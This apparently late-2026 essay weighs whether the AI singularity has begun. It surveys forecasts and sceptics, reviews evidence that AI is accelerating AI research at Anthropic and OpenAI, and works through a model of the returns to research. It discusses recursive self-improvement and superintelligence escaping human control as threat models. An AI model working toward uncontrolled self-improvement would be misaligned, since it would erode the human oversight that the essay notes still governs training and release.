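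A traveller falling into a black hole could work out when she would cross its horizon, even if she felt nothing as she crossed. The horizon of a non-rotating black hole has a radius of about three kilometres for each solar mass, so a hole of four million solar masses, roughly the mass of the one at the centre of the Milky Way, has a horizon with a radius of some 12 million kilometres. She would need a theory that tells her where the horizon lies and a measurement of her own position. Researchers have many measurements of AI but no such theory. The nearest equivalent would be a tested estimate of how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next, and of how strong that feedback must be to sustain itself.

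An attempt to stop or reverse AI's development would be more direct evidence, because if it succeeded, the world would not have passed a point of no return. Hassabis said at Stanford that the leading laboratories are in a prisoners' dilemma, in which a company that takes more time over safety loses ground to one that does not. Each company might therefore be able to switch off its own machines but be unable to stop the race. A halt that every leading developer observed for months would be much stronger evidence that the world could still turn back.

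The *FAI FAQ draft*, an introduction to the singularity idea, attributes a different event horizon to Vinge, one that limits what people can predict. This version is easier to test, because anyone can score a dated forecast. If informed people's forecasts about AI began to fail much more often than before, and kept failing, that would be a sign that we had crossed the horizon. Amodei's experience so far suggests that we haven't.

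### Amodei's exponential

In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the underlying technology's exponential growth over the previous three years had gone about as he expected. Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026) summarises a January interview in which he explained the idea to Bloomberg. He described a smooth process, more than a decade old, in which AI's cognitive ability doubles every 4 to 12 months, depending on the measure, and he rejected the picture of AGI as a single moment of arrival. That range is wide, since over two years a quantity grows 4-fold if it doubles every 12 months and 64-fold if it doubles every 4 months.

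Amodei also uses the idea of exponential growth to make a political argument. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings* whom two hobbits try to rouse before an army cuts down his forest. He writes that four years earlier AI models could barely write a sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the software at the leading AI developers. Slow institutions struggle to keep up with exponential growth because each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. People could therefore fall behind, as the loose meaning of "singularity" requires, even if the curve has no special point.

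Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, while growth toward a singularity has a shrinking one. The function 1/(10 − t), which has a singularity at t = 10, starts at 0.1 when t = 0. It doubles by t = 5, 7.5 and 8.75, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, its growth is exponential. If it improves four times as fast, its growth follows a curve like 1/(10 − t). A steady doubling time would therefore mean that AI's contribution to its own development was not yet strong enough to put progress on such a curve.

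Thorstad (2024) describes the singularity as a "fundamental discontinuity in human history", after which humanity's fate depends largely on how it interacts with artificial agents. Smooth progress can still cause such a break. A river that rises two centimetres an hour does little to a town until it reaches the top of the flood wall. Amodei expects something similar when AI amounts to a "country of geniuses in a data center". Fortune (2026) reports that in a January essay he thought this might happen within one to two years. The following month, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (Patel, 2026), he gave it one to three years and called it nearly certain by 2035. An exponential has no end, so he presumably means that the curve is close to the level that matters. Clark, his cofounder at Anthropic, says the singularity has begun, but the two men seem to disagree more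 about the word than about the technology.

### Dates and predictions

Ray Kurzweil still places the singularity almost two decades away. In October 2025 he said that by 2045 people will have fully merged with AI and their intelligence will have expanded a millionfold, according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025). He had given Science Friday the same date earlier. He also stands by his 1999 forecast that AGI will arrive by 2029. On a podcast described in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he said 2026 would bring many things that remind people of AGI but would not convince them. He and Hassabis now roughly agree on when AGI will arrive, but they date the singularity about 16 years apart because Hassabis associates it with AGI's arrival and Kurzweil with people merging with AI.

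| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What he expects | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Early 2026 | AGI | 2031 to 2036, at the earliest |
| Hassabis | May 2026 | AGI | 2029 to 2031 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Amodei | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | Early 2027 to early 2028 |
| Amodei | January 2026 | "Powerful AI" | Possibly early 2027 to early 2028 |
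| Amodei | February 2026 | A "country of geniuses" | Early 2027 to early 2029 |
| Kurzweil | 1999, since repeated | AGI | 2029 |
| Kurzweil | October 2025 | People fully merged with AI | 2045 |

Amodei's first forecast in the table, which Kanchwala reports from the World Economic Forum in Davos, covers the same period as the one he made a year later. That period begins in January 2027. Amodei's definitions vary a little, but he has not moved the dates later.

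The view that the singularity is near predicts that today's shortcomings will limit AI for a while longer, with people still choosing the research goals and agents still starting each job as newcomers. Developers should then overcome these shortcomings by about 2028 or 2029, and research should speed up noticeably more than it has so far. People who say the singularity has begun need only the present acceleration to continue, while those who say it is not close expect the shortcomings to last. If AI systems began to run AI research by themselves while still lacking continual learning, Hassabis and Bostrom would have been wrong about what was missing, and Clark's early announcement would look more justified.

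The dates are a weaker test than they appear. Amodei said only that powerful AI might arrive within one to two years, so its absence in 2028 would not prove him wrong. Hassabis's latest range does not begin until late that year. Hassabis's next forecasts may be more informative. If in October 2028 he still puts AGI two to three years away, his predicted dates will have slipped by as much time as has passed.

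## The case that it has not begun

Hassabis, Bostrom and Amodei expect an enormous change and differ from Altman and Clark mainly over its date, but the sceptics dispute more than that. Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known critic of generative AI, thinks no definition of the singularity fits the world of 2026. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, doubt that it makes sense to ask whether machines have overtaken people. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, says the talk is invented.

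### Marcus on the definitions

In August 2026, soon after Altman's podcast, Marcus complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of the people announcing the singularity had defined it. As far as he knew, nobody else had asked them to, so he tested the definitions himself. People have not merged with AI through brain implants, as Kurzweil expects. Technology has not grown beyond human control, because people can still switch the systems off. Marcus doubts that the future has become unforeseeable, and he calls the idea that Good's ultraintelligent machine exists "laughable". The age of abundance that Musk promises has not arrived either.

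The complaint is fair to Musk and Altman, but less fair to the Collisons, who said they meant an inflection point in long-term trends, or to Clark, who gave his definition two months after Marcus wrote. Marcus's list includes neither of those meanings. The closest item is growth beyond human control, but people might still be able to stop a process that is too fast for them to follow.

So Marcus refutes the strict claims but not the loose one. He might answer that the loose claim is too vague to be worth refuting, but that would be a reason to measure the pace of change, not to think it hasn't risen. His position is also milder than his title suggests. He expects superintelligence some day, though most likely not this decade. He doubts that any single moment will deserve the name "singularity" and considers Hassabis's word "foothills" safer.

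### Riemer and Peter on the missing ladder

Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, think the word has a precise meaning, which they credit to Vinge, whereas Marcus thinks nobody knows what it means. They say the singularity requires machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence and begin to improve itself so fast that people can no longer predict or control the result. They argue that today's systems do neither, and point out that a model cannot improve itself while it runs because its weights are fixed.

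Their objection to the word "exceed" is more fundamental. They argue that human intelligence belongs to a living body with needs. People learn continuously by acting and sensing, and their goals come from having to eat, sleep and belong. A language model has no body and no needs, but its developers have trained it on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. It drafts contracts better than nearly everybody but is very bad at some things any child can do. Riemer and Peter conclude that there is "no single ladder" that people and machines are both climbing. They think people imagine one because the systems talk like us.

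Test results support them on this point. GPT-6 Astra corrected physicists' calculations but did far worse than ordinary people at questions such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. An overall score would depend on how much weight the tester gave each skill, and there is no objectively correct way to set those weights.

However, the loose meaning of "singularity" doesn't depend on such a score. People could see that steam engines moved goods faster without deciding whether an engine was better than a horse overall. If AI speeds up research beyond what people can absorb, Kahn's definition applies, whatever kind of intelligence the AI has.

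Even the strict meanings can make sense without a single scale of intelligence. Good's definition requires a machine to outdo every person at every intellectual activity, and such a machine would come out ahead however those activities were weighted. An intelligence explosion could also start with a much less capable machine, since the feedback Good described runs through one activity, the design of better machines. Riemer and Peter could reply that this activity depends on abilities rooted in a human life, such as a sense of which problems matter. That is reasonable, but it is a prediction about what machines will fail at, and the next few years will test it.

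Their two points are also in tension. If there is no answer to whether AI or people are more intelligent, then AI has neither surpassed people nor fallen short of them. On that view, Altman's statement, taken strictly, is meaningless rather than wrong.

### The ten tasks

Marcus supports his verdict on Good's machine with a list of ten tasks, of which he counted "no more than two" as done. The list comes from a bet he made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of AGI. If AI systems can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs a 10 in 11 chance of winning, or about 91%, to break even on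 average. Each man has promised to donate his sum even if he wins, which lowers the stakes.

A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible with roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, so a task doesn't fail just because no company has attempted it. The systems may be tailored somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate ones would not count. Marcus and Brundage left out anything that needs a robot.

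| Task | Level | Shown by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including its twists, jokes and characters' motives | Ordinary adult | Unclear |
| 2. Do the same with a new novel | Ordinary adult | Probably |
| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | Ordinary adult | Unclear |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Partly |
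| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Unclear |
| 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Expert | Partly |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human involvement | Best humans | Probably not |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human involvement | Best humans | Probably not |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human involvement | Best humans | Arguable |
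| 10. Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Best humans | Probably |

A year ago, the novel was the task AI was most likely to pass. Jessica Taylor, who scores public forecasts each year, judged in *2025 in AI predictions* that AI could perhaps pass this reading comprehension task by the end of 2025.

The case for the tenth task is now even stronger. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) notes that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A system that can write that much formal mathematics can presumably translate an ordinary published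 proof. But to meet the terms of the bet, the system must succeed on 20 papers out of 20, from different areas. Someone must also confirm that each formal statement means what the original author meant, because the computer cannot check that.

The evidence is indirect for films, obituaries and legal briefs. Understanding a film requires the kind of inference that the bookcase question tests, sustained for two hours. A program can look up every case a brief cites, so avoiding invented cases looks achievable, but the judges would have to decide whether the brief is persuasive.

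Video games show how much depends on the wording. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* after several months and about 112,000 steps, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a blog post that scores its author's January forecasts. In June Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, perhaps not far from a ten-year-old's time. But these games are old, and the internet is full of advice on them. At the newer card game *Slay the Spire 2*, agents using purpose-built software won 6 of 10 runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one, which is far short of quickly mastering almost any new game.

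The claim about code is hard to support because it includes the word "reliably". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would complete half of the software tasks that take a person years or decades, if the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the forecast drops to tasks that take hours or days. The second figure matters more to a customer who wants 10,000 lines of code without a bug.

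AI seems furthest from writing good books and screenplays. Planned Obsolescence describes the year's progress as otherwise impressive, but mentions "how poor AI agents' writing still is" and reports finding no AI-written text adventure as good as the best human ones.

The ninth task is the hardest to judge. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing". He adds that Alpöge guided the work for months, that the proof fills 250,000 pages, and that nobody has yet drawn general lessons from it about how to do mathematics. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, has a similar weakness. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reports that mathematicians told NPR they were not learning much from it.

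A result can change a field later, once people have understood it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for the papers OpenAI released in October. But in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many things with them. If he is right, the judges may find in 2027 that a discovery made in 2026 shifted a paradigm after all.

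Marcus's count was about right, then, if it includes only demonstrated successes, although the bet's looser test of feasibility might add one or two. Brundage still has a year, but if AI remains unable to meet the tests for books and screenplays, he needs all eight of the others. At one point, 54 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

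Marcus wrote the condition "little or no human involvement" into the bet two years ago, so he didn't invent it in November to play down the Riemann proof. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) describes a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics promise to reconsider when AI solves a great mathematical problem, and then don't. That criticism doesn't apply to Marcus on the ninth task.

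One clear failure on the ten tasks is enough to show that Good's machine doesn't exist. But a system that writes dull screenplays might still speed up science or design a better system.

AI has done best where a computer can check the answer, as with proofs and much code, and worst where only a reader can judge it. In October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI's unreleased model might be a real step toward AGI, or might owe its success to automatic proof-checking and not be general at all. OpenAI had disclosed too little about its method or its failures for anyone to tell which.

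Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about dangerous AI, draws a more worrying conclusion from the same pattern. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that the methods should extend to anything people can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI". Much AI research does consist of changing a program and seeing whether a score goes up. If Yudkowsky is right, AI could stay mediocre at writing novels and still enter the loop Good described.

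### Huang's "all made up"

Huang told Axios in a July interview that talk of a singularity, of life in a simulation or of conscious machines is "all made up", according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic ‘complete nonsense’*. He thought warning people was fine but that it was "absolutely inappropriate to make things up".

His reasons mostly concern the harm such talk does. Axios (2026) reports that he fears it will frighten workers and companies away from AI and lead Washington to restrict the technology because of scenarios that have not happened. In a spring interview that Fortune (2026) covered, he gave the example of graduates who decide against software engineering just when the country needs more engineers. A false claim that the singularity has begun can do damage, but that damage isn't evidence that the claim is false, so the claim still has to be checked.

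His evidence is about employment. He distinguishes a task, such as reading a scan, from a job, such as caring for patients, and says the number of radiologists has risen by about 20% because AI lets each of them see more people. If so, that counts against predictions of mass unemployment. It doesn't count against Clark's claim about science, because laboratories could make discoveries ten times as fast as before while hospitals hired more radiologists.

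Huang is bolder than Hassabis about AGI. "I think we have achieved AGI," he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March, as TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang says AGI has been now been 'achieved'* reports. He then described an AI system creating an online service that millions of people use for a short time, but put the likelihood of a hundred agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. By Hassabis's definition, the system he described would not be AGI. Huang and Altman therefore disagree partly about words, since Huang uses "AGI" for a modest achievement and treats the singularity as science fiction.

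By September Huang was telling CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, and that people who stirred up such fears must have "ulterior reasons". Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Huang still called concerns about AI safety legitimate and wanted companies to treat them as an engineering problem. But he now wanted the industry to go as fast as it could. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that a few weeks earlier he had said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control.

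Dina also objects to the forecast of zero, which leaves no room for error about a technology that keeps surprising its makers. The zero matters little to whether the singularity has begun, because a singularity need not end the world, and the one Kurzweil predicts would be good.

### Interests

Huang's charge of ulterior motives seems to fit some of the people who say the singularity has begun. Stripe used its singularity letter to argue that a privately held company was best placed for such a consequential moment, according to Primack and Lawler. Investors in a private company can't easily sell their shares, so its founders have a reason to tell them that waiting will be worthwhile. Stripe also sells to the companies at the centre of the AI boom. Its users include 88% of the firms on Forbes's list of 50 leading AI companies, and the share of its revenue from AI and crypto businesses more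 than doubled in a year.

Anthropic's share offering and OpenAI's fundraising give Clark and Altman a similar interest, because investors will pay more for a company at the start of a new era than for one that sells useful software. Marcus thinks making outlandish claims is practically part of a chief executive's job.

A speaker's motive is a reason to give his word less weight, but it doesn't refute his claim or weaken his evidence. Clark's test scores would be equally strong evidence if a critic had quoted them. Altman's "This is the moment" loses the most weight because it rests on his judgement alone.

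Some of the same people also ask for limits on their own work. Amodei has called on the industry to slow the development of its most capable models, and has proposed independent safety evaluators and international cooperation. Hong reports that Altman, who used to argue that regulation would hold companies back, has since made similar appeals. Companies don't usually promote a product by asking for limits on it, but these appeals may still serve their interests, because limits that applied to every competitor would burden the leaders least. Huang suspects some companies of seeking rules "to their advantage", and Axios mentions critics who think that safety campaigns could entrench Anthropic and OpenAI in the market.

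Huang's own interest is just as plain. Nvidia supplies chips for much of the industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI, so he gains if customers believe AI is powerful and loses if governments or frightened customers hold it back. His statements that AGI has arrived and that the singularity is fiction both suit that interest. At a Goldman Sachs conference in September, he accused the cybersecurity industry of spreading alarm before launching new products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Denying a problem could also protect demand for Nvidia's chips.

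Marcus sells no chips, but he has a public reputation as a sceptic and a bet to win.

Few bond investors seem to be betting on an economic singularity, and their expectations are useful evidence because they lose money if they misjudge the future in either direction. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes up real interest rates (rates after inflation). The economist Basil Halperin uses a rule of thumb that each extra percentage point of growth adds about a point to real rates. If investors believed in growth of 10% a year, real rates would be near 10%. Fortune (2026) reports that real rates have risen three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but remain nowhere near that level. Investors can be wrong, however, and bond prices reflect expected growth rather than discoveries.

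### Forecasting records

People have been announcing the singularity or predicting its date for 60 years. In 1965 Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away. Kurzweil's dates, 2029 for AGI and 2045 for the singularity, are still in the future.

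Musk's record is worse, because he keeps choosing near dates. In 2022 he told Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered to bet against him in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake on that forecast to $10 million.

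In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence, which Taylor records him defining as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and would come "next year for sure". That deadline is the end of this month. By July 2026 he was saying that the singularity had begun because AI is superhuman "at many things", which is a much weaker standard. An announcement repeated every year would be correct in the year the singularity came, but it wouldn't help anyone identify that year.

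Amodei has also predicted progress too soon. In 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which Taylor scored as false in the relevant sense. Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor found that most of the forecasts about 2025 overestimated AI, but she warns of a selection effect, because people who expect little progress seldom publish dramatic predictions.

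Cautious forecasters have made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI's progress. In a 2022 tournament, people with proven records of successful prediction gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. The philosopher Dan Williams recounts this in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (22 November 2026), and notes that a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI's development up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. A week before the Riemann proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035, according to Yudkowsky. Planned Obsolescence estimates that AI reached milestones in 2026 some 30% to 50% faster than its author predicted in January.

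People who predicted AGI or superintelligence by a near date have mostly been too early, while careful forecasters expected specific feats in mathematics later than they happened. Both errors make sense if AI advances fastest on problems with checkable answers and people then assume either that everything else will follow at once or that nothing will. The definition of the singularity that Marcus dismissed most quickly was the loss of the ability to predict what comes next. A few famous forecasts that were too late don't establish that prediction has broken down, but they make his confidence on that point look premature.

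### What a responsible sceptic concedes

Williams is himself sceptical of what he calls the superintelligence perspective, the view that within a few years AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable people, and that those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. But he thinks a responsible sceptic must accept how fast AI's abilities are growing. He rules out dismissing the models as fancy autocomplete, assuming that human abilities rest on some mysterious mechanism that no machine could have, and confidently predicting that deep learning is about to "hit a wall", a phrase he links to an essay Marcus published in 2022.

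One of his general reasons for doubt is that extraordinary things rarely happen, so a claim about the fastest transformation in history should start with a low probability. The principle is sound, but it only sets the starting point. Suppose a sceptic starts at 1%, and the results of 2026 are twenty times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds then rise from 1:99 to 20:99, which is a probability of about 17%. A person could still reasonably doubt the claim at 17%, but could no longer ignore the possibility that it is true.

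Williams concedes that he knows of no decisive argument against the superintelligence perspective. He thinks the best objections show at most that its supporters are wrong about speed and scale, not about where AI is heading. If those objections are right, self-improvement will be slower and superintelligence more uneven than supporters expect.

Huang fails this standard because his "all made up" and his 0% leave no room for him to be mistaken. Riemer and Peter partly meet it. They call the systems remarkable and agree that they are improving, but they come close to treating a living body as necessary for intelligence. Marcus now meets most of it, regardless of what he wrote in 2022.

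The believers could be right about the direction of change without the singularity having begun. Clark's claim is about how fast change is happening now, and a sceptic can accept every concession on Williams's list and still ask for evidence that change has sped up. Williams thinks the mere possibility that the believers are right should weigh heavily in decisions about safety, so those decisions don't have to wait for that evidence. Marcus doesn't expect superintelligence this decade, but he warns that it could escape human control when it comes unless work on safety improves radically.

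## Is AI speeding up its own improvement?

Good's intelligence explosion depends on the design of better machines. Companies that do this work have begun to publish figures on how much of it they give to AI. Most of the figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which decide what to release. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that outsiders have little other evidence. It also warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

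### Who does what in the loop

To build a better model, a company has to choose a question, write code, run experiments, judge the results and train the next model.

People still choose the questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) sorted the output of the company's agents by type of work, and high-level planning made up a minimal share. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

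Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of smaller choices. The company found 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone on a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whose choice was better. Anthropic's best model beat the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The company picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its users, but the rise suggests that its judgement is improving. Deciding what to investigate is harder. When METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

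By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, and by October Clark was saying that the company's researchers produced almost ten times as much code as in its first four years. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the new code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have attempted. In April Claude made more than 800 repairs that the supervising engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. Such repairs are useful, but they may do little to speed up the development of the next model.

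AI agents still struggle with the hardest code. OpenAI published a second set of figures on 18 November, in the follow-up to its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. They did much better at checking on training runs, succeeding 79% of the time.

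AI is strongest at running experiments towards a goal that someone else has set. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. At OpenAI, agents worked fewer hours than people until June. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record that month, although OpenAI notes that it had much more computing power than in 2025.

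People are still needed to judge the results, and two experiments with whole research projects show why. In the first, Anthropic had a team of agents study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes the second experiment. Researchers supplied the questions behind two of their own unpublished papers, and agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The researchers reviewed the papers that the agents wrote and firmly rejected both. Two papers are a small sample, but these agents may have done worse because they had to decide for themselves what counted as a good result, while Anthropic's agents could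 use a score to check whether an idea had worked.

OpenAI's records of everyday work also show how much agents depend on help. In the six months to July, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. By November, Udinmwen reports, agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Clark wrote in the spring that his colleagues were moving from doing the work to checking it, and that people often slowed the agents down. Anthropic has an automated reviewer to help with the checking, but when the company ran it on old code, it caught only about a third of the bugs that had caused past incidents on its website.

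Agents also help with the last step, training the next model. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours, a job that would have taken an engineer two or three days. AI has taken over much of the middle of the loop, but people still control both ends, including whether to start a large training run, stop it or release the result.

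### How much faster the work goes

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and there is good reason to distrust such polls. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May and judged that the answers provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

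METR later examined Anthropic's internal data, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far that the loop has begun to work. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), METR's main finding is that the abilities of Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

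A twofold acceleration is compatible with an eightfold rise in code. If a project takes 100 hours, half of it coding, and AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project now takes about 6 hours of coding and 50 hours of other work. That makes it only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only twice as fast unless AI also shortened the other work.

Readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) notes that METR also relied on Anthropic's private index of AI capability instead of the better-known public one.

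Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units like a thermometer's. A rise from 20 to 21 degrees is the same amount of warming as a rise from 30 to 31, but nobody knows whether ten points at the top of a capability index represent as much improvement as ten points at the bottom. Progress that looks twice as fast on one index could be 1.5 or 3 times as fast on another reasonable scale, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

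Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues against inferring an explosion from how much work a company delegates to AI. A company can hand tasks to AI without automating the whole process, and even automating the whole process may not speed up progress. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release products only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. Anthropic's chart grading the automation of its own work still shows the highest level at 0%. Narayanan's argument is a good reason to discount the 80% and eightfold figures, but it has less force against METR's estimate, which concerns the models the process produced.

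### Improvement across generations

Good's argument only requires that each machine help build a better one, which can happen from one generation of models to the next. Riemer and Peter argued that a model can't improve itself because its weights are fixed while it runs. That is true of any single model, but it doesn't rule out improvement across generations.

Fixed weights slow the process down. A person who spends a month on a difficult experiment understands the problem better afterward. An agent can leave notes for the next agent, but its weights do not retain what it learned unless someone turns the experience into training material. This is why Hassabis and Bostrom regard continual learning as something AI still needs. Without it, each round of improvement has to wait until a company trains a new model.

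Several investors are still betting that AI will be able to improve itself. Discovery Loop, the start-up that Jeff Dean left Google to launch, plans to use its automated research system first to design its own AI, with money and computing power from Google. Axios also reports that Richard Socher's company, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to develop self-improving AI. OpenAI has hired Lilian Weng, a cofounder of Thinking Machines Lab, to lead its work on the same goal. This spending shows that experienced people consider the goal realistic, though investors also fund projects that are unlikely to succeed.

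### The mathematics of the loop

Better AI does more research, but each improvement uses up some of the easier ideas. Whether self-improvement speeds up or fades depends on which effect is stronger. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Davidson (2025) express this balance as a single number, r, the returns to research.

Let A stand for the quality of AI software, in the sense that when A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. Suppose that AI supplies all the research effort, so that effort grows in step with A. The growth rate of A is then

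g = c · A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant that sets the starting speed. The exponent λ is the effect of effort. If λ = 1, twice the effort produces twice the progress, and if λ = 0.5, it produces only about 1.4 times as much, perhaps because the agents duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The returns to research are r = λ/β.

If λ = 1 and β = 2/3, then r = 1.5. When A doubles, AI does twice as much research, but each unit of research achieves only 0.63 times as much as before. Progress is therefore 2 × 0.63 = 1.26 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 0.794 times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9.5 and the third 7.6. Infinitely many doublings would take 12 ÷ (1 − 0.794), or about 58 months, so in the model A becomes infinite in less than five years.

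If ideas get harder to find twice as quickly, with β = 4/3 and r = 0.75, a unit of research achieves only 0.40 times as much after each doubling as it did before. Twice the effort no longer makes up for that, so every doubling takes 1.26 times as long as the last. After 58 months, when the other curve has reached infinity, A is about 12 times its starting value. There is no explosion, even though AI still does all the research and improves itself.

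| Doubling of A | Months if r = 1.5 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 9.5 | 12.0 | 15.1 |
| Third | 7.6 | 12.0 | 19.0 |
| Fourth | 6.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| Fifth | 4.8 | 12.0 | 30.2 |
| Total for five | 39.8 | 60.0 | 100.4 |
| Total for all | 58 | No limit | No limit |

No real process would follow the first column to its end. By the ninth doubling, A would have to double in under two months. Eth and Davidson discuss the possibility that training time for new systems would become the bottleneck. If every doubling needed a two-month training run, growth would become exponential, with A doubling every two months. This would no longer be a singularity in the mathematical sense, but A would still grow 64-fold every year.

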